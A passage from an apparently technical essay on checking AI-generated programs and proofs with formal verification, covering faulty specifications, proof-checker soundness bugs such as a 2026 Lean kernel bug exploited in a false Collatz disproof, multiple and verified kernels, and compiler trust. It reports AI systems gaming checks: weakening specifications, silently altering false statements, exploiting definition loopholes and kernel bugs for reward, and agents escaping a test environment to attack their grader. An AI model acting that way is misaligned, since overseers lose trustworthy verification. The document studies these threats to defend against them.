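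Wrong specifications are one possible cause, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests themselves could also explain some failures. A more direct check covered the specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the tests. Only 535 of these specifications (40.7%) had a precondition equivalent to the official one and a postcondition that accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones.

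Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 programs that the Rust verifier Verus had accepted. Language models had written both the specifications and the proofs. The researchers checked for trivial specifications, wrong verdicts on test cases, and differences from a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the programs passed all three checks. Just 104 had a provably trivial specification, so most of the suspected errors were subtler.

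A specification's failure to match the reference is weak evidence that it is wrong, because it means only that Verus could not prove the two equivalent. About a quarter of the accepted programs had stronger evidence against their specifications, usually a test case that the specification judged incorrectly. The study used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), 92% of the preconditions and postconditions that models wrote preserved the functions' intended behaviour, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. Most of those failures do little harm because the rejected proof alerts the user, who gets no such warning when a weak specification has a valid proof.

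### When the generator writes the specification

In Necula and Lee's method, the host publishes the safety policy and the supplier has to meet it. If the generator writes the specification as well as the code, it chooses the set *S* of allowed runs. A hostile generator could include every run in *S*. It could also write a reasonable-looking specification and hide an exception in a definition that few people will read.

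A specification can be wrong even when the generator isn't hostile. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the claim instead of fixing the program. A model can also write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the specification. If it thinks "sort by date" means newest first when the user wanted oldest first, its program can match its specification and still be wrong.

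A model may even correct an error without telling the user. In an example that Tolmach and Klaus take from a benchmark called FaithformBench, a model had to translate this deliberately false step into Lean:

> if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, although no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. This made the theorem vacuous, so Lean could prove the false step. Every specially trained translation model tested on the benchmark made such silent corrections, and the models that were best at translating true statements made them most often.

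A model can also describe the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several machines in agreement. Claude returned essentially the general description from the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus report that, across leading models, nearly 100% of such descriptions had correct syntax, while scores for agreement with the actual code were around 46%.

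### Translating ordinary language into logic

People usually describe what they want in ordinary language, so a model that writes specifications has to translate it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no AI system can translate every mathematical statement faithfully.

Their main example begins with a textbook that lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients and a certain number of variables. The author picks one of them, *p*, and defines *m* as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation

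> *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*m* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is elementary, but the remark assumes that *m* exists. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no such number, and a faithful translator should decline to translate the remark.

A translator that always responds correctly must therefore determine whether *m* exists. Bastounis and colleagues show that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial:

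1. For any computer program, there is a polynomial *p* such that the equation has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program halts on input *n*. This follows from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, and nine unknowns are enough.
2. For this polynomial, *m* exists exactly when the program fails to halt on at least one input.
3. A perfect translator would therefore reveal, for every program, whether it halts on all inputs.
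4. That question is harder than the ordinary halting problem. No algorithm can answer it for every program, even with the help of an imaginary device that always knows whether a given program halts on a given input.

Definitions that alternate "for every" and "there exists" more times lead to harder problems, without limit. Bastounis and colleagues therefore call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". More precisely, it is harder than any problem at a finite level of a standard ranking of unsolvable problems.

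Checking the translation in Lean does not solve the problem. Suppose *p* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. The equation always has the solution *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so *m* does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes *m* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

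The theorem is about a single procedure that must respond correctly to every statement in an infinite family, so it does not imply that any particular short specification is hard to translate. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, yet anyone can see that a loop over ten cells does. The specification "Put the numbers in order and keep all of them" does not depend on an unsolved question about polynomials, and a person can compare it with its two-line translation into logic.

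A translator is also less constrained if it may answer "I don't know" or ask the user. It can then avoid mistakes by declining difficult cases, just as a sound checker rejects some harmless programs. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) notes that software can always list possible readings of a sentence, and that only the choice of the faithful one is uncomputable. For a software specification, the user can often make that choice.

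Much of the paper by Bastounis and colleagues addresses a different question, whether a Lean proof follows the same reasoning as the written one. In OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, one Lean estimate uses five extra derivatives where the written version uses four. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem. Certifying software requires only that the theorem be proved, because the host does not need information about how the producer arrived at the proof.

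Lean's default value is dangerous in software specifications. Suppose a specification requires a search function to return the smallest position at which an item occurs in a list, and defines that position with a Lean function that returns 0 when there is none. The required answer is then 0 both when the item is missing and when it comes first, so a program that reports missing items as found would satisfy the specification.

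### Ways to check a specification

The simplest safeguard is to read the proved statement and, as with the xv6 theorems, the definitions it uses. Xena Project describes a Lean theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement takes a few lines, but its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. It also helps to check that the theorem is the right one. Of the 290 or so mathematics papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that lacks a statement of the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

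Reading a specification is most worthwhile when it is a policy that covers every program, such as a sandbox's memory rule, which can be short enough for many people to examine. Specifications for individual tasks get less attention, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) warns that even experts can miss subtle errors in them. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious reference specifications, they judged 36 to be possibly defective. One lacked a guarantee. After they restored it, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had seemed to differ from the reference proved equivalent to it.

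AI can help with the reading. After the JALR fault was discovered, Alex Hicks used an AI agent to list every theorem about SP1 with its assumptions and judge whether each was reasonable. This process revealed the contradictory assumptions about SLTI and the wrong widths for the loads. Gunton thinks manual review of the assumptions alone would have missed them.

#### Testing a specification

A specification can be tested with examples, much like a program. For sorting, a tester might start with the input [3, 1, 2], for which the specification should accept the output [1, 2, 3] and reject an empty list. The faulty specification at the start of this section accepts both, so this one example exposes the fault.

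Wang and colleagues measured how well such tests work by altering specifications that matched their references. They made 943 altered versions, all of which Verus still accepted with the original program, and ran their test cases on each one:

| Change | Altered versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes more inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition admits more inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition allows more outputs | 415 | 334 |
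| Postcondition allows fewer outputs | 72 | 0 |

The tests detected 81.8% of the changes overall. They detected none in the last group because the original program still met the stricter postconditions, so all its outputs passed. Those changes do not weaken the guarantee for that program, but they could cause Verus to reject another correct program.

The 81 undetected changes in the third group are more worrying because they weaken the guarantee. Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2% of the generated specifications that passed every available test.

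#### Proving that a specification makes sense

Proofs can cover cases that no example does. Before relying on a specification, its writer can try to prove simple consequences, sometimes called sanity theorems:

- At least one input satisfies the precondition.
- For some input, the postcondition rules out at least one output.
- The output of a sorting program is as long as its input.
- Each input has only one correct output.

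The first check would have exposed the SLTI error, because no row satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The faulty sorting specification fails the third check, because it allows an empty output for any input. The fourth suits tasks with a single right answer, but not tasks that allow several, such as the driver's free choice of a queue slot. None of the four would detect a specification that sorts in the wrong direction, since that also has one output of the right length for each input. To catch a mistake like this, the specification's writer has to think of a theorem that it would violate.

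Contradictions can also arise in the middle of a program. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) gives a Dafny example in which the specification of a function called `Find` says that the result lies strictly between two limits. A program calls `Find` with the limits 0 and 1, but no whole number lies strictly between them. If Dafny assumes the specification is correct without checking it, it can prove anything after the call, including that an item is 45 when the program searched for 47. Verifiers commonly look for such errors by trying to prove a contradiction at various points in the program. Most earlier techniques detect only vacuous proofs, so the paper proposes measuring coverage, or how much of a program its proof uses.

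#### Comparing independent descriptions

Clover, which Chuyue Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether a program's code, its formal specification and its description in ordinary language agree. The faulty sorting specification should fail this kind of check, because a description such as "returns the input in ascending order" implies that all the numbers are kept, while the specification allows some to be dropped.

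Agreement among the code, specification and description is weaker evidence when the same model wrote all three, because one misreading of the task may put the same mistake in each. Wang and colleagues found a related result when they had a language model rate accepted specifications from 0 to 1. The ratings averaged 0.93 when the model compared each specification with the generated code but 0.78 when it compared them with the reference specification, so agreement with the code overstated how well the specifications captured what was required.

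A separate AI judge can still miss errors in a specification. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus specifications in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books and could not find a translated statement without a fatal error, although Meta had reported that 56% of the book's target statements had been translated.

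Comparing descriptions is more informative when one comes from outside the generator, as the RISC-V tests did for SP1. The outside description can also be a published standard, an older program that does the same job, or examples from the user. For a new task, the user's examples may be the only independent evidence.

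## When the checker is wrong

A correct specification gives no protection if the checker accepts an invalid proof. The clearest sign of a faulty checker is that it accepts a proof of False, the statement that is never true. Every statement follows from False, so a generator that can prove it can certify any program against any specification. Developers call a fault that allows this a soundness bug.

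*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates three questions that critics of such proofs often confuse. Does the statement follow from the axioms? Is the checking software sound? Does the formal statement mean what people intended? Anyone who runs a checker to answer the first question relies on the checker being sound.

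### Small kernels and proofs that others can recheck

Most of a proof assistant's code searches for proofs, and there is far too much of it to keep free of bugs. In the 1970s Robin Milner's group designed Edinburgh LCF, a system in which bugs in the search code could not produce false theorems. It stored theorems in a protected data type whose values only a few functions could create, one for each rule of inference. One of these functions takes the theorems "*A* implies *B*" and "*A*" and returns the theorem "*B*". A search program may call the functions in any order, but if it supplies "*A* implies *B*" and "*C*", it gets an error. These functions make up the proof kernel, and Isabelle still works this way.

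The design also saved memory. According to the 1979 LCF manual, quoted in Paulson's *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (2012), the system no longer had to keep whole proofs because the protected type already guaranteed the theorems. The drawback is that the user has a theorem but no proof to show anyone else, so someone who doubts the kernel can only run the same kernel again.

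The de Bruijn criterion requires a system to produce complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. It is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began the Automath project in the late 1960s. Lean and Rocq meet the criterion. In Lean, a statement is a type, a proof is a term of that type, and checking the proof means checking that the term has the type. Anyone can write a program that does this, in any language, without trusting the original checker. A host can also store its certificates and recheck them whenever someone fixes a bug in the checker.

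Isabelle can record proofs too, but it has fewer independent tools for checking them. In a mailing-list exchange with Paulson, another Isabelle developer, Makarius said he would like to see a shared definition of the logic, a second implementation of the underlying programming language, and a separately maintained checker based on both.

Some features enlarge the trusted base again. Lean's `native_decide` settles a claim by running compiled code, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, and that bugs in compiled code have already led to proofs of False. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, including the ones that `native_decide` adds, so a host can refuse proofs that depend on them.

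### Verifiers that rely on a solver

Dafny and Verus have no small kernel. Like GNATprove, they turn a program and its specification into formulas for an automatic solver, usually Z3, and accept the program if the solver reports that no formula has a counterexample.

If a solver fails to prove a true formula, the verifier rejects a correct program, and the programmer notices. But if it wrongly reports that a formula has no counterexample, the verifier accepts a false claim without warning. A defect that causes this is called a soundness bug, and a solver has a lot of code that could contain one. In 2020 Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su tested Z3 and another leading solver, CVC4, by combining formulas whose answers they already knew. They found dozens of bugs, most of which affected soundness.

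The translation into formulas is also part of the trusted base. Much of the work on generated code depends on tools that use this translation, including Moon and Varshney's agent loop and nearly all of Philipp's encryption software. Some solvers can now produce a proof with each answer, as the one used for Sun's Linux patches does. This brings them closer to meeting the de Bruijn criterion.

### Soundness bugs in Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

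Small kernels have had soundness bugs as well. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle accepted a circular definition. The user first announces a truth value *c* without defining it. Next comes a type *T* whose elements are "true" and *c*. Finally, the user defines *c* as the claim that *T* has two different elements:

- If *c* is true, both elements of *T* are "true", so *T* has only one element and *c* is false.
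- If *c* is false, *T* contains "true" and "false", so it has two elements and *c* is true.

Either way there is a contradiction, and False follows. Isabelle checked for circular definitions but did not trace them through types. Its developers have since extended the check.

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) attributes the recurring reports of unsoundness in Rocq to the many features that interact in its kernel. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven more proofs of False in Rocq.

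Lean's designers had hoped to avoid this with a simpler kernel. According to Carneiro, nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added features to make it faster, and some of them introduced bugs. Lean's existing independent checkers also could not read Lean 4 proofs.

The worst period came in the summer of 2026. Lean users can write metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes a file and help to build its proofs. A hostile metaprogram can interfere with a kernel in the same process. The safer procedure is to export the finished proof as a text file and check it separately. Some of that summer's bugs worked only in the first setting, while others also survived in the exported file:

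| Fixed | Fault | Effect on a separate check of the exported proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel allowed undefined variables in one kind of definition | None |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a type check in some nested data types | The official kernel accepts a false proof |
| 10 August | Three more soundness faults and one possible one | One of the three gets through the official kernel |
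| 14 September | The kernel combined remembered answers incorrectly | The official kernel accepts a false proof, but the independent checker nanoda rejects it |
| 14 September | The kernel could misjudge what counts as a proposition | Both the official kernel and nanoda accept a false proof |
| 14 September | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Kernels that do not use this runtime are safe |

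AI found several of these. Patrick Hulin discovered the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026). OpenAI's internal models found the three from September, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported them. According to Lean, all three need a deliberately constructed input and do not arise from ordinary source code.

The fault in the remembered answers shows how a speed improvement can break a kernel. To check types, the kernel constantly tests whether two expressions are equal. The test can miss equalities, so it may confirm that *A* equals *B* and *B* equals *C* yet fail to confirm that *A* equals *C*. The kernel stored positive answers in groups of equal expressions, which put *A*, *B* and *C* together. The result for *A* and *C* therefore depended on which pairs the kernel had already tested. A proof built to exploit this could get different results for the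 same pair and derive False from the disagreement. The repaired kernel stores each pair separately.

A bug outside the kernel can also mislead a user. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor marking a very short, invalid proof as checked. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts part of a string, which the security firm found while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6.

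### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The bug fixed on 28 July became public through the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem that is almost a century old. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no unfinished steps, and Lean reported that it used no axioms. Both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. Kumar's company uses a different, verified checker, and according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he was using the bug to help launch it.

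Three days later Kiran Gopinathan, who had found the overflow in Lean's runtime that spring, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers posted a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix, and a new release came out the same day.

The proof had fooled the two checkers through unrelated bugs:

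- **The official kernel** did not check one part of certain nested data types, so an expression there could have the wrong type.
- **nanoda** did check that part. But when an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda did not confirm that the record was of the type the expression named.

The proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that the official kernel never checked. Security engineers call this kind of fault "type confusion" because the software treats a value of one type as if it had another. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix was a week old when the Lean bug became known, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

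A third checker, Lean4Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these data types is a port of the official code.

Kumar thinks the overlap with the nanoda report was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggests that models had become good enough around that time to find such bugs.

Reviewers, including Claude, soon saw that the disproof was a cheat. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, would also have caught the bad expression, so the proof used a metaprogram to send it straight to the kernel. But the bug was serious for anyone who relied on the kernel alone. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used it to prove that 0 = 1 with all kernel checks switched on, and also pointed out that Lean had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities privately. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass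 via Mismatched Structure Projections* now lists the bug as a medium-severity security flaw.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" and concludes that relying on a small, audited kernel is a deep flaw. It blames nanoda's failure on blind spots that the two checkers shared. That is wrong for the Collatz proof, because the two bugs were different and each checker correctly handled the point that the other missed. The explanation fits one of the September bugs better, since nanoda and the official kernel both accepted the same false proof about propositions. The paper also proposes no better alternative to a small kernel. A verifier without one would have more code to check for bugs, and probably more bugs.

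Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. He did not gloat, since Isabelle has also had soundness bugs and someone might find another. His title suggests that he thinks Lean's kernel does too much, which is a different complaint from the critic's. LCF's kernel had one short function for each rule. Lean's kernel has built-in support for nested data types, fast arithmetic and records, and two of these played a part in the Collatz case.

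### When the generator looks for the bug

Honest users almost never encounter a soundness bug. Bugs that survive testing tend to occur in cases the developers never thought of, which mathematicians have no reason to construct, so for decades a kernel with a few undiscovered bugs was good enough in practice.

Rewarding a generator for proofs that a checker accepts can teach it to exploit the checker's soundness bugs. Suppose it receives 1 point for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise, and the claim it has to prove is false. No valid proof exists, so the generator can earn the point only through a soundness bug, and training favours any behaviour that finds one. Such tasks are easy to set by accident. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems, including missing assumptions, which can easily make a true statement false.

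There is some evidence that generators take such shortcuts. The same paper reports that Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks from one group of AI agents because of a loophole in a definition, with no real proof. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, discuss OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 while working on hacking exercises. The agents' first target was the program that graded them.

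De Moura expects more cases like Kumar's. He writes, in a comment that Brossard quotes, that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Lean's guide to validating proofs now classes any unreviewed AI-generated proof as potentially malicious. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends the strictest available checks wherever a proof earns a reward in training.

Max and Thomas, who both work on formal methods, have a $256 bet. Max predicts that by September 2027 someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes the strict checks but has a flaw that takes experts at least 48 hours to find. He argues that models trained this way reliably learn to cheat, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found the kernel bugs on request or while trying to earn a reward. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks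 that an exploit has to use unusual operations, which experts can search for, and that a proof built to fool one tool tends to look wrong in another. He worries most about volume, because a small trick is hard to find in 100 million lines.

Thomas's defence suits mathematics, where a surprising theorem attracts experts who have time to examine its proof. A computer that checks a certificate before loading a program does so in milliseconds, and nobody examines the proof for an ordinary software update. A false certificate could therefore go unnoticed, even if any expert would find the error in an hour.

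### How much several checkers help

Suppose an invalid proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a checker. If the host runs several checkers whose failures are independent, the chances multiply:

> P(all *k* checkers accept) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

With three such checkers, an accidental error would get through once in a billion times. If the failures are related, the gain is smaller. For two checkers *A* and *B*, the general formula is

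> P(both accept) = P(*A* accepts) × P(*B* accepts, given that *A* does)

If checkers *A* and *B* each accept 1 in 1,000 invalid proofs and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 in a million. But if *B* also accepts a tenth of the invalid proofs that *A* accepts, because one checker was copied from the other or both programmers made the same mistake, the rate rises to 1 in 10,000. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program, and each version was run on a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people find the same cases difficult.

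A generator that searches for bugs weakens the protection further, even if the checkers have nothing in common. It does not have to submit proofs at random until one happens to pass every checker. It can look for a bug in each checker separately, then build one proof that uses them all, as the Collatz disproof did. Suppose it takes 1,000 attempts on average to find a bug in one checker:

| Number of checkers | Chance that an accidental error passes them all | Attempts needed to find a bug in each |
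|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3,000 |

Against accidents, each new checker multiplies the protection by 1,000. Against a search, it adds only another 1,000 attempts.

These figures assume that the bugs can be combined, but a proof that exploits one checker may contain something that another rejects. According to Lean's notes on the Collatz bug, that bug was easy to combine with others. The figures also assume that every checker has an exploitable bug. If each of three checkers independently has one half the time, all three are vulnerable at once one-eighth of the time. The risk to a host facing a generator that searches for exploits therefore depends on whether bugs exist and how quickly someone fixes them.

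### Keeping the proof's code away from the checker

The simplest defence is to stop the generator's code from running anywhere near the checker. Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator for this, which Lean recommends for any proof that may be malicious:

1. Someone the host trusts writes a challenge file, which states the theorems and leaves out the proofs.
2. The generator submits its solution. Comparator builds it in a sandbox, so that a hostile metaprogram cannot reach the rest of the machine.
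3. Comparator exports the finished proof to a text file, which contains no code that could run.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the theorems and every definition they use match the challenge, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. One or more kernels check the proof. A "paranoid" setting runs several that different people wrote.

This would have stopped the bug fixed on 22 July, which could be exploited only from inside the same process. It would not have stopped the Collatz disproof unless one of the kernels was a current version of nanoda. Lean's guide lists what the user still has to trust, including the sandbox, comparator's own code, the logic, the challenge file, and the assumption that no bug affects every kernel at once. Thomas suggests running the solution in a verified sandbox, which would remove the sandbox from that list.

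Mathematicians have begun to expect this kind of check. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarises criteria from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard for accepting a major Lean proof: it must match a trusted statement, build without errors, prove exactly the target theorem, and pass a check by an independent kernel.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Independent kernels help only if they are good and actually differ. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. Breitner (2026) explained in January that its tests consist only of exported text files, so it measures checkers, not defences against hostile code.

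Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a proof of False that relies on the fault in the remembered answers. Of the 18 programs listed, 12 reject it, including nanoda, Lean4Lean and the current official kernel. Four accept it: an old version of the official kernel, two other checkers, and a program that only reads the file. One crashes, and one declines to give a verdict.

A second check also takes little time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* reports that nanoda checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 16 minutes, and the proofs about Cedar in 76 seconds. It accepted none of the Arena's invalid proofs. This is only limited reassurance, because many of the tests come from known bugs, and developers repair their checkers to pass them.

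The number of checkers also overstates how different they are. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified copy of nanoda, which probably shares any bugs in the code its author left unchanged. The verdicts in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* differ from nanoda's on several tests that have no agreed answer, so the two programs behave differently, but their code could still have a common origin. A host that wants independent verdicts has to check where each checker's code came from.

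### Checkers that have been proved correct

A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker itself is sound. In its simplest form, the theorem is:

> ∀*φ* ∀*c*: the checker accepts *c* as a proof of *φ* ⇒ *φ* follows from the rules of the logic

The checker's correctness theorem applies to proofs designed by a hostile generator as well as to accidental errors, so it is pointless for the generator to search for a bug in the verified code. The theorem's protection depends on how much of the running checker it covers.

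Milawa, which Jared Davis developed in the 2000s, begins with a small checker that accepts only simple, long-winded proofs. That checker verifies a proof that a more powerful checker accepts only theorems the small one could also prove, and the more powerful one then takes over. After several such steps, Milawa can check proofs that skip much of the detail. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved in HOL4 that the whole system is sound, down to the x86 machine code that runs it.

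Candle is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Its soundness theorem says that any statement it presents as a theorem is true in the standard interpretation of its logic. Candle is written in CakeML, whose verified compiler carries this guarantee down to machine code. Candle does not read Lean proofs, though, so a host that adopts it has to ask for proofs in a different logic.

MetaRocq defines Rocq's logic inside Rocq and includes a type checker that its developers proved correct. It covers most of the logic but leaves out some features, such as modules. The proof assumes that calculations in the logic always finish.

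Lean4Lean, by Mario Carneiro, is a complete checker for Lean written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. The proof of its correctness is unfinished. By 2024 Carneiro had defined Lean's typing rules and proved basic facts about them, but he had also found an error in his earlier proof that an expression has essentially only one type. He had to treat that claim as a conjecture, and the checker's correctness depends on some version of it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports proofs for parts of the kernel and one soundness bug found during the work. In September 2026 the missing pieces still included the rules for nested data types, the source of the Collatz bug.

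| Checker | What the proof covers | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Milawa | The whole checker, as machine code | HOL4 and a model of the processor |
| Candle | The whole checker, as machine code | HOL4, a model of the processor, and an assumption about set theory |
| MetaRocq | A checker for most of Rocq's logic | Rocq, the assumption that calculations finish, and the tools that compile the checker |
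| Lean4Lean | Parts of a checker for Lean | The unproved parts, Lean's compiler and its runtime |

The last entry matters in practice because one of the September bugs was in the runtime, where a counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. A checker written in Lean uses that runtime, so even a complete proof about the checker's source code would not have ruled out the bug. Lean now also comes with two kernels that its guide describes as verified, con-leche and con-ron. Con-ron is written in Rust, so a host that runs both does not depend on a single language's compiler and runtime.

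### Who checks the checker?

A proof that a checker is sound needs a second checker to verify it. If the second checker is faulty, the proof may be invalid, and verifying that checker requires a third. Running a checker on its own soundness proof does not end the chain either.

The same problem arises for the logic. Suppose a checker correctly applies the rules of a theory *T*, and *T* proves that a program *P* is safe. The program might still be unsafe if *T* proves false statements. Kang and Kim show that for a safety property it is enough that *T* is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction:

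1. Suppose *T* proves that *P* is safe, but *P* is not.
2. Then some input *x* makes *P* violate its specification after some number of steps *s*.
3. Anyone can confirm this by running *P* on *x* for *s* steps. *T* contains enough arithmetic to describe that finite calculation, so *T* proves that the violation occurs.
4. *T* therefore proves both that *P* is safe and that it is not, so *T* is inconsistent.

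Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, in his second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The logics of Lean, Rocq and HOL all have enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply. A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent, but then someone has to trust the stronger theory. Carneiro proved in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with any finite number of additional axioms about very large sets. Candle and MetaRocq need assumptions for the same reason. Their developers could prove that the checkers follow the rules of their logics, but had to rely on outside assumptions for the consistency of those rules.

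The bugs found so far have little to do with the limit that Gödel's theorem puts on certainty. Mathematicians have worked with the usual axioms of set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction. The Lean faults of 2026 were missing checks, a badly designed cache and an overflowing counter. These are all programming mistakes that a proof about the checker could in principle rule out.

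A compromised tool is a more practical worry. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker modifies a compiler so that it does two things:

- When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
- When it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these modifications to the result.

The attacker then deletes the modifications from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong, but whenever the old executable compiles it, the new executable contains both modifications again. The same attack could make a proof checker accept certain false proofs, even if its source code had been proved correct.

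David A. Wheeler developed a test for such attacks called diverse double-compiling. Let *s* be the source code of a compiler and *c* the suspect executable, which supposedly came from compiling *s* with itself. The tester needs a second compiler, *t*, from a different origin:

1. Compile *s* with *t*. The result, *c*₁, will differ from *c* byte for byte, because *t* chooses different instructions. But if *t* is honest, *c*₁ behaves as *s* says it should.
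2. Compile *s* with *c*₁ to get *c*₂.
3. Compare *c*₂ with *c*. If *c* is honest, both came from the same source through compilers that behave identically, so they should match in every byte.

The test requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same source. A mismatch shows that *c* does not correspond to its source, though the reason may be harmless. A match shows that *c* contains nothing missing from *s*, unless *t* carries the same hidden modification. The second compiler can be slow or produce inefficient code, since the tester uses it only once. Wheeler applied the test to GCC and reproduced its executable exactly. CakeML's verified bootstrapping addresses the same threat by deriving the compiler's machine code inside a proof assistant.

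Diverse double-compiling makes an attack harder because the attacker has to compromise two unrelated tools in the same way, though some tools must still be trusted. Using several proof checkers has the same effect. Both methods lose their value if a single generator wrote both the tools and the program they check. AI agents can now write a compiler in two weeks, and a proof kernel is much smaller. Three kernels written by one model in three languages would share no code, but they might share a misunderstanding of the logic or a deliberate flaw.

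## From certified programs to safe systems

If the checker is sound and the hardware behaves as its model predicts, a certified program does what its specification requires. Even if the specification is right, people may be in danger, because the program is usually one part of a hospital, an aircraft or a power grid, and its specification covers only that part.

### A safe write and a safe dose

Suppose each cell of the ten-cell array holds the hourly dose, in millilitres, for one of ten infusion pumps, and a program stores 7 in cell 3. The claim that the program never writes outside the array is about machine states:

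> for every state *s* that the program can reach: if *s* is about to write to *a*[*i*], then 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9

A model of the processor defines every term in this formula. The claim that the program harms no patient has another form:

> for every state *s* that the program can reach, and every situation *w* in which a hospital may use the pumps: the doses in *s* harm nobody in *w*

A processor model defines neither *w* nor "harm". A dose of 7 millilitres may be right for an adult in one hospital and fatal for a newborn in another, even if the two computers' memories are identical, so a formula about machine states alone cannot distinguish these cases. Stating the claim requires a model of the drug, the patients' bodies and the nurses, who may connect pump 3 to the wrong person. It also requires a definition of harm that compares each outcome with what would have happened without treatment, because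 many useful drugs have side effects.

Engineers can prove a substitute property, such as "no dose exceeds the limit recorded for that pump". The computer stores both the dose and the limit, so this is again a claim about machine states. Doctors still have to choose the right limit, and staff have to record it for the right patient.

### The case for building AI safety on proofs

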